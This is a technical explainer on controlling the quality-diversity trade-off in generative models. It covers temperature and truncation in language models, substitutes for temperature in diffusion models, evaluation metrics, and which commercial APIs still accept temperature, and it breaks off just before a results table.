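# Controlling the trade-off between quality and diversity in generative models: temperature in language models and its substitutes in diffusion models

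## What temperature is, and how the two kinds of model generate

A generative model is a program that estimates a probability distribution from examples, such as texts, photographs or protein structures, and samples from that distribution to make new ones. Temperature, written T, is a number that adjusts how a trained model samples. At T = 1, the samples follow the distribution the model learned. Below 1, probable outcomes become even more probable, so the samples are safer and more alike. Above 1, rare outcomes become more likely, so the samples vary more and go wrong more often. The term comes from statistical physics, where a hot system moves among many states and a cold one settles into those of lowest energy.

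Most language models generate text autoregressively, one piece at a time, and temperature is a setting that can be implemented in one line of code. Most generated images and video come from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, call diffusion models and the closely related flow models the principal means of learning and sampling high-dimensional distributions, from images to proteins. Diffusion models have no setting equivalent to temperature, so researchers have proposed many substitutes.

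### Why anyone would depart from the training distribution

A generative model is trained to match its data, but some uses call for samples that are less varied than the data, or more so. *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models* (Xu, Wu et al., 2025) gives an example of each. A program that estimates how far away each point in a photograph lies should return the most likely answer, because a range of plausible depth maps is of little use to someone who needs one. An artist trying out designs wants many different pictures, even if some are less typical of the data. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (Li, Aksan et al., 2026) adds that a model that reproduces its data faithfully also reproduces the imbalances in the data, so it reliably generates common kinds of image but hardly ever generates rare ones.

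Another reason to lower the temperature is that models trained to maximise the likelihood of their data tend to overestimate how variable the data are, as *Full-Glow* (2020) notes, and so occasionally produce implausible samples. Likelihood training penalises a model heavily for giving a real example almost no probability, but only lightly for giving some probability to implausible ones. Sampling at a lower temperature reduces the excess variability and, up to a point, brings the samples closer to the data.

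When a model's outputs become less diverse, the cases that were already rare are the ones lost. Ho and Salimans (2021) warn in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that reduced diversity can do harm in deployed models when the data already underrepresent some groups or cases.

### The tempered distribution

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to a whole sample x, meaning a complete text or a complete image (for continuous data, p is a density). The tempered distribution is

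p_β(x) = p(x)^β / Z_β, with β = 1/T.

Z_β is the sum of p(x)^β over every possible sample, or the integral for continuous data, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent β is the inverse temperature. Raising probabilities to the power β raises their ratios to the same power, so if one sample is three times as probable as another, it becomes nine times as probable at β = 2 and about 1.7 times as probable at β = 0.5. All samples become equally probable as β approaches 0, and the probability concentrates on the most probable sample as β grows without limit.

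Real distributions have modes, regions where the probability concentrates, such as one type of image among several. A simple example is a distribution on a line with two bell-shaped humps far apart, one holding 80 per cent of the probability and the other 20 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Tempering changes this distribution in two ways at once.

| β | T | Share of the large hump | Share of the small hump | Standard deviation of each hump |
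|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.25 |

The shares change because each mode's weight is raised to the power β and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, which is mode reweighting. The widths change because a Gaussian raised to the power β is again a Gaussian, with its variance divided by β. Each mode therefore narrows when β is above 1, which is within-mode narrowing, and widens when β is below 1. Li and colleagues use an example with three modes of weight 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The target weights are 0.586, 0.207 and 0.207 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 they are 0.381, 0.309 and 0.309, so the first mode still has the largest weight.

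The rule for the shares is this simple only when the humps have equal widths. If two humps have the same weight but one is half as wide, the narrow one gets two thirds of the probability at β = 2 because it is taller. In d dimensions, the ratio between their shares is 2^d to 1. Images have thousands of dimensions, so tempering a distribution over them can overwhelmingly favour a tight cluster, even if its original share was tiny.

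Users do not always want both effects. Li and colleagues want rare modes to appear more often, but they do not want each mode to widen, because that yields blurry images that resemble nothing in the data. Xu and colleagues keep the weight of every mode and change only the spread around it, which they call local temperature scaling. Both groups use the term "temperature", but neither aims for the tempered distribution.

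### How autoregressive models generate

Tempering a distribution over whole samples looks hopeless at first, because Z_β runs over every possible sample. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries there are about 10^94 texts of only twenty entries each. Autoregressive models avoid the sum by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writing its probability as a chain:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

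Each factor is the probability of the next token given those before it. The network reads the text so far and puts out one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

The program draws one token from this list, appends it to the text and repeats. To apply a temperature T, it divides every logit by T before the softmax. Suppose "The soup was" has three possible continuations, "hot", "cold" and "blue", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Since exp(ℓ/T) equals exp(ℓ) raised to the power β = 1/T, dividing by T gives exactly the tempered distribution of the next token. The normalising sum takes almost no compute because it covers only one vocabulary.

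Changing the temperature of each next-token distribution is generally not the same as changing the temperature of the distribution over whole texts, as Dieleman (2022) points out in *Guidance*. The two are equivalent if the tokens are independent. Otherwise they can differ, because each step rescales the odds of the next token without accounting for how probable the best continuations after it will be. The token-by-token method still works well in practice. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes adjusting the sampling procedure as a common strategy for balancing quality and diversity, but notes that several studies have found limits to what temperature can do.

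### How diffusion models generate

A diffusion model offers no such list of options. It works on continuous data, where an image is a long vector of pixel values, and training begins by spoiling the examples. Take a clean image x₀, pick a noise level t, and mix in Gaussian noise ε, an independent random number for each pixel value:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε.

Here α_t is the fraction of the image that remains and σ_t is the strength of the noise. At the lowest noise level the image is intact, and at the highest it is almost pure noise. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) put the two main recipes for adding noise in one framework. The "variance exploding" recipe keeps the image at full strength and adds noise until the image is obscured. The "variance preserving" recipe fades the image as the noise grows, so the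 overall variance stays bounded.

If p_t is the density of the noisy images at level t, the score is ∇ₓ log p_t(x), the gradient of the log density. It is a vector with as many components as the image, and it points in the direction in which the density increases fastest. For a single Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the score is −(x − μ)/v, so it points back to the mean and gets longer with distance. Dieleman notes that the score does not depend on the normalising constant, because the logarithm turns that constant into an added term whose gradient is zero. A network can therefore learn the score without computing an integral over all images.

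A diffusion model learns the score by predicting noise. During training, the network receives the noisy image x_t and the time t, and learns to predict the noise ε with the smallest squared error. Many clean images could have led to the same x_t, so the best prediction is the average of the noises that could have produced it. Dividing that average by −σ_t gives the score, an identity that Mirafzali and Marinescu trace to integration by parts.

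To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the corruption backwards. Song and colleagues build on a result that Anderson published in 1982, according to which the reverse of a diffusion process is itself a diffusion process:

dx = [ f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ₓ log p_t(x) ] dt + g(t) dw̄.

Time runs backwards here, so dt is a small negative step. The term f(x, t) is the systematic change that the forward process makes, such as fading the image. Multiplying it by a negative dt undoes the fading. In the variance exploding recipe, this term is zero. In the second term, the two minus signs cancel, so the sample moves along the score towards more probable images, at a rate set by g(t), which is how strongly the forward process added noise at that level. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) stresses that the score is the only unknown in the drift.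 The model's designer has already fixed f and g.

The equation adds noise during denoising because the pull alone would reduce the variance too much. For example, suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the current noise has variance 3, so the noisy values have variance 4. The next step should lower the noise variance by 0.1, leaving a total of 3.9. The score at x is −x/4, so the pull multiplies every value by 1 − 0.1/4 = 0.975, which lowers the variance to about 3.80. Adding fresh noise of variance 0.1 brings it back to about 3.90.

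The alternative is to pull half as hard and add no noise. This multiplies every value by 0.9875, and the variance is again 3.90. This deterministic sampler, which Song and colleagues call the probability flow, drops the last term of the equation and halves the second. They prove that it passes through the same densities p_t as the stochastic version. Its only randomness is in the starting noise, so the same starting noise always gives the same image.

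The proof assumes an exact score and infinitely small steps, and real samplers have neither. Song and colleagues compared the standard stochastic sampler with the deterministic one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. With a thousand steps and the variance preserving recipe, the stochastic sampler scored 3.24 and the deterministic one 3.59. With the variance exploding recipe, they scored 4.98 and 15.41, respectively.

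A sample settles into one mode as the noise falls. If the two humps from the earlier example are at −3 and +3, noise of standard deviation 10 merges them into one broad hump centred at −1.8, and the score of a noisy value gives little hint of which side it will end on. By the time the noise has fallen to 1, the humps have separated and most samples are committed to one of them. Images behave similarly. Dieleman (2023), in *Diffusion language models*, describes how the sampler fills in large-scale structure first and fine detail later, and Li and colleagues find that the early, noisy steps settle the composition of a picture.

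Both kinds of model build a sample step by step. At each step, a language model computes the probability of every option for the next token, and a temperature can adjust those probabilities directly. A diffusion model instead computes a direction in which to change the noisy image. The probability of the finished image depends on the whole sequence of steps, so a temperature can't adjust it directly at any single step.

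### The control that earlier image models had

Image generators that preceded diffusion had something like a temperature, which acted on their random input. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. Its generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image in one pass, and is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. During training, the random numbers come from a standard normal distribution. At sampling time, Brock and colleagues redraw any number whose magnitude exceeds a threshold, a method they call the truncation trick. As they lowered the threshold from 2 to 0.04, the images of a class converged on one typical picture.

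Brock and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, at a resolution of 128 × 128. They used FID and the Inception Score, which rises as a classifier recognises the objects more confidently but does not penalise a lack of variety within a class. Without truncation, BigGAN had an FID of 8.7 and an Inception Score of 98.8. Moderate truncation improved both, to 7.7 and 126.5. Truncation strong enough to maximise the Inception Score raised it to 206 but worsened FID to 25, because FID penalises lost variety. Some of the larger generators produced saturated, distorted images when given truncated input. Only 16 per cent of the trained models tolerated truncation, compared with 60 per cent after Brock and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps the network's filters dissimilar.

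Truncation narrows the input, and its effect on the images' probabilities depends on the generator. The connection is exact in *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018), a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps Gaussian noise to images and back, so it gives every image a computable density. To sample at "reduced temperature", Kingma and Dhariwal multiplied the standard deviation of the noise by a factor below 1. At a factor of 1 the faces looked noisy, possibly because the model overestimated the variability of the data, and Kingma and Dhariwal judged 0.7 the best compromise between quality and diversity. *Full-Glow*, a later conditional version that scored its images with a semantic classifier, found an optimum near 0.8 for its own task.

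This shrinking gives the true tempered distribution if the network uses additive layers, which shift values without stretching them. The mapping then changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, so the density of an image is proportional to the density of its noise, and tempering the noise tempers the images equally. Multiplying a Gaussian's standard deviation by τ raises its density to the power 1/τ², up to a constant, so β = 1/τ². (Kingma and Dhariwal print the exponent as the square of their temperature, which would flatten the distribution; the correct exponent is the inverse of the square.) Their temperature of 0.7 therefore corresponds to β ≈ 2.04, or T = 0.49. If the layers also stretch values, the volume factor differs from image to image, and shrinking the noise no longer gives the true tempered distribution.

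The deterministic diffusion sampler also maps noise to images, and Song and colleagues showed faces made by rescaling its starting noise in this way. But this mapping, too, stretches some regions more than others, so the result is generally not the tempered distribution.

In 2021 Ho and Salimans compared diffusion models with BigGAN and Glow. They wrote that until classifier guidance, a technique that steers each sampling step with the gradient of an image classifier, "it was not known how to generate 'low temperature' samples" from a diffusion model. Direct attempts, by scaling the score or adding less noise, had failed. They thought guidance had solved the problem. In 2025, however, Buzzard's *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* found that diffusion models of text had no natural counterpart to temperature, and Xu and colleagues objected that guidance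 trades diversity for likelihood but does not temper the data distribution. They wrote that the methods that do temper it require either further training or far more computation for each sample, and that an efficient method for models already trained "remains an open challenge".

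## How to measure quality and diversity together

Anyone who tests a substitute for temperature has to measure quality and diversity together, because almost any control can raise one at the expense of the other. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that a quality score can badly mislead by itself. They examined generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text, whose designers had reported better sentences than ordinary language models produced. In one standard test, a known network wrote the training texts, so researchers could score generated text exactly by its negative log-probability under that network (lower is better). The published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, and an ordinary language model scored 9.40. Lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50. At a temperature of 0.001 its score improved to 4.58,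 even though the model writes the same sequence over and over at that setting.

### The quality-diversity curve

Measuring diversity as well as quality can still leave it unclear which of two models is better. On a set of news sentences, an adversarial model called SeqGAN scored 0.09 for quality and 0.27 for repetition, while another, LeakGAN, scored 0.27 for quality and 0.51 for repetition. LeakGAN's sentences were better but more repetitive. It might be the better model, or it might only behave as SeqGAN would at a lower temperature.

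Caccia and colleagues vary the temperature of each model and plot quality against diversity at every setting. If one model's curve is better at every level of diversity, it is the better model. If the curves cross, each model is better over part of the range. In their experiments, the ordinary language model did better than the adversarial ones along the whole curve. At a temperature of 0.8, for example, it scored 0.32 for quality and 0.41 for repetition, better than LeakGAN on both. Adversarial training had sharply reduced the randomness of the models' output, which looked like an improvement when only quality was measured.

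The same reasoning works for comparing two controls on one model, and Buzzard applied it to diffusion models of text. A new control is an improvement only if it gives higher quality at equal diversity. If its points lie on the old control's quality-diversity curve, users could get the same results by adjusting the old control.

Caccia and colleagues suggest the area under the curve for those who need a single number, but the area depends on the range of temperatures tested. In one experiment they stopped lowering the temperature once the output was so repetitive that a second language model trained on it predicted real text no better than a table of word frequencies. The ordinary model reached that point at a temperature below 0.5.

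A curve is also only as reliable as the measures on its axes. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) repeated the sweep with a newer adversarial model. This model scored slightly better than the ordinary one on a distance between sentence embeddings, but scores based on a separate language model suggested that the ordinary model's samples were more diverse. The paper concludes that the newer model gives up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency. *ColdGANs* (2020) used the same kind of curve, with models built on the pretrained network T5, and reported the first case in which ordinary training did worse than adversarial training.

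### Measures for text

The quality score in those experiments was BLEU, which measures how many of a text's n-grams (runs of n words) also occur in reference texts. For example, "the cat sat down" has three two-word runs, and one of them, "the cat", also occurs in "the cat ran off", so the fraction is one third. BLEU combines these fractions for several run lengths. Self-BLEU, the repetition score, uses the model's other outputs as the references, so a high value means the outputs repeat one another.

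Both scores measure only overlap in wording, so two paraphrases with no words in common count as diverse, and so do two strings of random words. BLEU also rises with the number of references, so self-BLEU values are comparable only between samples of equal size. Nor does matching the BLEU of real text guarantee coherence. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that their model's BLEU matched that of real news, its sentences were sometimes grammatical but incoherent. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until the score for five-word sequences was twice that of the real text.

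For problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, a more direct measure is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, usually written pass@k. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that at a low temperature a model always solves one of two problems and never solves the other. Its average chance of solving a problem at least once is 0.5, whether it gets one attempt or ten. At a higher temperature it solves each problem 40 per cent of the time, so the average falls to 0.4 for one attempt but rises to 0.994 for ten. The best temperature therefore depends on the number of attempts, k, and a temperature sweep should include results for several values of k.

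In practice p is unknown. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, so evaluators draw n answers, with n larger than k, count the c correct ones and compute the share of all possible groups of k that contain a correct answer:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct answers out of 20 and k = 5, this gives 0.60, while the simple formula gives 0.56. The calculation has to be done for each problem before averaging, because an average p hides the difference between the two cases above.

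Pass@k rewards variety only when it leads to a correct answer, and ten different correct proofs count no more than one. It also rewards guessing. Ten random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options have a 94 per cent chance of including the right answer. And it reflects practical use only when someone can pick out the correct answer, which is realistic for code with tests but not for most questions.

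### Inception Score and FID

The Inception Score runs each generated image x through Inception, a network that assigns probabilities p(y | x) to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With p(y) as the average of these probabilities over all the images, the score is

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that its logarithm equals H(y) − H(y | x). The first term is the entropy, or spread, of the classes over the whole sample, and the second is the classifier's average uncertainty about a single image. The score runs from 1 to 1,000. A generator that knew one perfect picture for each class and repeated those pictures forever would score 1,000.

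The Inception Score is also fragile. When Barratt and Sharma switched between two versions of the Inception network with almost identical accuracy, the score of the same 50,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs changed by 11.5 per cent, enough to account for many claimed advances. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, but Inception's most common labels for its images included "milk can" and "threshing machine". The uncertainty of the network's predictions for these photographs was closer to that for random pixels than to that for ImageNet photographs.

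FID takes a vector of the same network's internal features for every image, fits a Gaussian to the real vectors (mean μ_r, covariance Σ_r) and another to the generated ones (μ_g, Σ_g), and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2} ).

With a single feature, FID reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the real (r) and generated (g) images. If the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with the right mean but half the spread has an FID of 0.25, and so does one with the right spread but a mean that is off by 0.5. FID therefore can't distinguish a generator that has lost variety from one that makes systematically wrong images.

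The same confusion occurs with real generators. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compared settings of StyleGAN, an adversarial generator of faces. Two settings had almost equal FIDs, although one produced good faces with reduced variety and the other produced varied faces that were nearly all broken. FID also often rose or fell by up to 14 per cent between consecutive training iterations of the same model. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) reports a later finding by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that patterns resembling ImageNet classes strongly influence FID. A small difference in FID is therefore weak evidence that a control works.

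### Precision and recall

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed measuring quality and diversity separately. They turn 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into feature vectors and draw a sphere around each vector that reaches its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. Together, the spheres around the real images approximate the region where realistic images lie. Precision measures quality as the share of generated images inside that region. Recall measures diversity as the share of real images inside the corresponding region around the generated ones. When they truncated StyleGAN's input completely, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed the truncation, recall rose and precision fell, so plotting the two at different truncation levels gives a quality-diversity curve for images.

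An outlier lies far from its neighbours, so its sphere is huge and includes images that resemble nothing in the data. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) add that precision and recall fail to detect when two distributions are identical. They propose density and coverage as replacements.

These measures have faults too. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (*Position*, 2025) ran simple tests on six pairs of them using artificial data, and every measure failed many of the tests. They concluded that none can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, and that the size of the data set affects all of them and still affects many at around 10,000 examples. They accept that an imperfect measure can still be useful. A sweep of one model with a fixed sample size needs only relative comparisons, which avoids the worst of these problems.

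Two of the failures bear directly on temperature. In one test, Räisä and colleagues reduced the weight of nine out of ten clusters at once, much as a low temperature does to the smaller modes. Coverage passed this test, but recall failed because it measures only whether generated images surround a real one, and a few samples from a mode are enough for that, even when the mode has become much rarer. In the other test, the generated distribution was much wider than the real one, and recall stayed high. A temperature that is far too high can therefore be mistaken for excellent coverage of the real distribution.

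### CLIP score and CMMD

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) defines the CLIP score as the cosine similarity between the vectors of a generated image and its prompt, averaged over the images. The score measures how well images match their prompts but not how diverse they are, so a hundred copies of one good image score as well as the original. In *CADS* (2023), Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues found the same CLIP score, 0.31, with and without a technique that made the images for each prompt clearly more varied. Li and colleagues note that CLIP-based scores often stop rising on prompts that combine several objects. They instead use the VQA score, which turns the prompt into a yes-or-no question and records the probability that a vision-language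 model answers "yes".

CMMD, short for CLIP maximum mean discrepancy, is a replacement for FID. It computes the similarity of image vectors within the real set, within the generated set and between the two sets. The distance is large when images are less similar across the sets than within them. According to *M3-Score* (2026), CMMD needs fewer images than FID, does not assume that the features are Gaussian, and avoids cases where distorting the images improves FID. It is less suited to medical scans, because CLIP learned from natural images. Like FID, CMMD combines quality and diversity in one number.

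### The Vendi score

The Vendi score measures diversity without any reference set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for entirely different ones. For n samples, they put all the pairwise similarities into an n × n matrix K, find the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n, which add up to 1, and compute

Vendi = exp( −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i ).

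Take four images that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs. K then consists of two 2 × 2 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. Dividing by 4 turns the ones into quarters, and each block of quarters has the eigenvalues 1/2 and 0. The two zeros contribute nothing to the sum, which leaves

exp( −½ ln ½ − ½ ln ½ ) = exp(ln 2) = 2.

The four images count as two. If three were identical and one different, the eigenvalues would be 3/4 and 1/4 and the score would be about 1.75, because the sample is less even. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 have the same eigenvalues, so they also count as about 1.75 images.

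A simple average of the similarities can miss duplicates. Friedman and Dieng tested molecule generators and found one that ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score. Its molecules included clusters of exact or near copies.

The Vendi Score has three limitations. Random noise scores high, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the score with a measure of quality. The score cannot exceed the number of samples, so a score of 12 means something different for 16 images than for 100. It also depends on the similarity function. On photographs of cats, Inception features separate breeds, while raw pixels mostly separate light pictures from dark ones. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula with a parameter q. It recommends values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they make the score more sensitive to rare items, and an infinite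 q for detecting duplicates.

### Samplers that depart from the data on purpose

FID and CMMD are smallest when the generated images have the same distribution as the reference set, but a sampler with a temperature other than 1 is meant to have a different distribution. For example, exactly tempering a perfect model of the single feature above at β = 4 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 and raises FID from 0 to 0.25, even though the sampler has done what the user asked. Li and colleagues make this objection to CMMD, writing that it "penalizes our method for doing exactly what we aim for".

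Some cooling can improve an imperfect model's FID, as moderate truncation did in BigGAN. The setting with the lowest FID is then the one that best corrects the model's errors, which may not be the setting a user wants.

| Measure | What it scores | Effect of departing from the data on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FID, CMMD | Quality and diversity in one number | Worsens even if the sampler is perfect |
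| Recall | Coverage of the real data | Falls as the samples narrow |
| Precision | Realism | Changes little while samples stay among realistic images |
| Inception Score | Recognisable objects and spread over classes | Often rises as variety within classes disappears |
| CLIP score, VQA score | Match to the prompt | None while the images still match |
| Self-BLEU, Vendi score | Diversity | None, as neither uses a reference set |
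| Pass@k | Correct answers, helped by variety | None while some answers are correct |

The safest way to evaluate an image sampler is to combine a diversity measure that needs no reference set, such as the Vendi score, with a separate quality check on each image. For that check, Li and colleagues use the VQA score for models that take text prompts and a classifier's accuracy for models that take a class. Both checks can miss defects, so someone has to look at the images as well. For example, one of the failures Li and colleagues show is a five-legged horse, which may still count as "a horse in a field".

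### A procedure for testing a control

1. Fix the model, the prompts and every other sampling setting. Include prompts that leave much open and prompts that leave little. Li and colleagues use 40 prompts in three groups, from "a dog" to descriptions of two objects and their positions, and report the groups separately.

2. Fix the compute per finished sample, counted in runs of the network and including any samples that the method discards. A method that needs twice as many runs should face a baseline with the same budget.

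3. Sweep one control from its neutral setting until quality or diversity clearly collapses. If two controls have to vary together, keep the settings that no other setting beats on both axes, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do when they compare training runs.

4. Draw the same number of samples for each prompt at every setting, from the same random seeds. Compute diversity within each prompt and then average. Pooling images from different prompts would conceal a model that draws only one picture per prompt. Li and colleagues draw 16 images per prompt, and Sadat and colleagues also match the seeds between methods.

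5. Repeat the sweep with new seeds and report an interval for both axes. Buzzard uses five seeds but gives error bars only for quality. Because the prompts and seeds match, an evaluator can subtract the two methods' scores prompt by prompt and compute the interval for the average difference, which is usually much narrower than the interval around either score.

6. Compare quality at equal diversity, reading between the measured points where necessary. Choose the final setting on one set of prompts and report its scores on another, since the best of many noisy settings will look better than it is.

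## Setting temperature and truncation in a language model

Programs that run language models usually offer truncation as a control alongside temperature. Truncation discards the least probable tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest before the program draws a token.

### The rules, worked on five tokens

Suppose that only five tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. At T = 0.5 these become about 0.73, 0.18, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.003. At T = 2 they become about 0.35, 0.25, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09. The ranking of the tokens never changes, but the least probable one is drawn about once in 380 times at T = 0.5 and once in 12 at T = 2. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs instead always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

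High temperatures are riskier than this example suggests, because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally, the program draws one of the others 1 per cent of the time at T = 1, 26 per cent at T = 1.3 and 96 per cent at T = 2. Each of the others is still very unlikely at T = 2, but their combined probability is large. In practice the improbable tokens are not equally likely, so the effect is usually milder.

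Truncation removes the low-probability tokens. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) compares four rules for setting the cutoff. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the five tokens after temperature scaling.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Kept at T = 0.5 | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | The k most probable | 3 | 3 | 3 |
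| Top-p, p = 0.8 | The smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | Every token at least m times as probable as the top one | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | Every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Top-p adds up the token probabilities, starting with the most likely token, until the total passes a threshold, here 0.8. At T = 1 the running total is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, so top-p keeps three tokens. At T = 2 it is 0.35, 0.59, 0.78 and 0.91, so top-p keeps four. The program then divides the probabilities of the kept tokens by their sum, which at T = 1 gives 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17.

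Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, here 0.1. At T = 1 the threshold is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, and four tokens meet it. At T = 0.5 the threshold rises to 0.073, and the third token's probability, 0.066, falls just below it.

Top-nσ works on the logits, which here can be the logarithms of the probabilities: −0.69, −1.39, −1.90, −2.66 and −3.51. Their standard deviation is 0.98, so with n = 1 the cutoff is −0.69 − 0.98 = −1.67, and two tokens remain. Dividing all the logits by T scales the gaps between them and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the same two tokens remain at every temperature. Top-k also keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature does not change their order.

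Top-k has a different weakness, because it keeps the same number of tokens whether one continuation is right, as after "The capital of France is", or hundreds are reasonable, as after "The next word could be". The other three rules adjust the number of tokens to how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

Min-p and top-nσ are easiest to compare when both are written in terms of the original logits. If the program applies the temperature first, the two rules keep a token when

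min-p: ℓ_i ≥ ℓ_max − T · ln(1/m)

top-nσ: ℓ_i ≥ ℓ_max − n · σ.

The min-p window, measured in logits, widens in proportion to the temperature. With m = 0.05, a common setting, min-p keeps a token at T = 1 if it is at most 20 times less probable than the top one. At T = 3, it keeps tokens that were up to 8,000 times less probable than the top one before temperature scaling.

### The order of operations

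Temperature changes which tokens top-p and min-p keep, so the result depends on whether temperature or truncation is applied first. With top-p at 0.8 and T = 2, applying temperature first keeps four of the five tokens, and the fourth has a 14 per cent chance of being drawn. Truncating first uses the original probabilities and keeps only three, so the fourth token can't be drawn. Below T = 1, truncating first keeps more tokens than applying temperature first.

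The order can matter greatly when the vocabulary is large. In the example with 50,000 unlikely tokens, top-p at 0.95 keeps only the top token if it is applied before temperature. If a temperature of 1.3 is applied first, the top token's probability is only 0.74, so top-p also keeps about 40,000 of the others to reach 0.95. Min-p at 0.05 keeps only the top token in either order, because the probability of each other token stays far below a twentieth of the top token's.

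Inference engines, the programs that run trained models, differ in whether they apply temperature or truncation first. By default, llama.cpp truncates first, according to La Rosa. mistral.rs applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p or min-p, according to its manual page *Sampling parameters*. The same settings can therefore produce different text in the two engines. llama.cpp's server also has default values for top-k (40), top-p (0.95) and min-p (0.05), so a user who sets only a temperature may be truncating without knowing it.

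### Which models still accept a temperature

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can apply all these rules to it. Default temperatures are typically between 0.6 and 1.0. When La Rosa checked in July 2026, the default was 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp and 1.0 for the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral recommended 0.15 for its instruction-following models.

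The most capable commercial models no longer let users set temperature or truncation. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support custom values for temperature or top-p. The model also does not return log probabilities, so users cannot do the sampling themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, as on Claude Fable 5.1, and warns that some values return an error.

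Anthropic began removing these settings several models earlier. The reference page for its Ruby library marks top-k and top-p as unsupported on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, lists the sampling parameters as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. It describes the effort setting, which sets how much work the model puts into a response, as the remaining control. Effort does not set how varied the answers are, so it is not a substitute for temperature.

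Some of OpenAI's cheaper models may be an exception. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that reasoning models accept a temperature and top-p when their reasoning effort is set to "none". OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra among the models with that reasoning setting. A forum post is weak evidence, so a developer should test the request before relying on it.

### How much accuracy a higher temperature costs

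La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The models answered 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Each model answered each question three times at every temperature, with the same prompts, length limits and grading. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro without truncation. "Cut off" is the share of answers still unfinished at the limit of 1,024 tokens.

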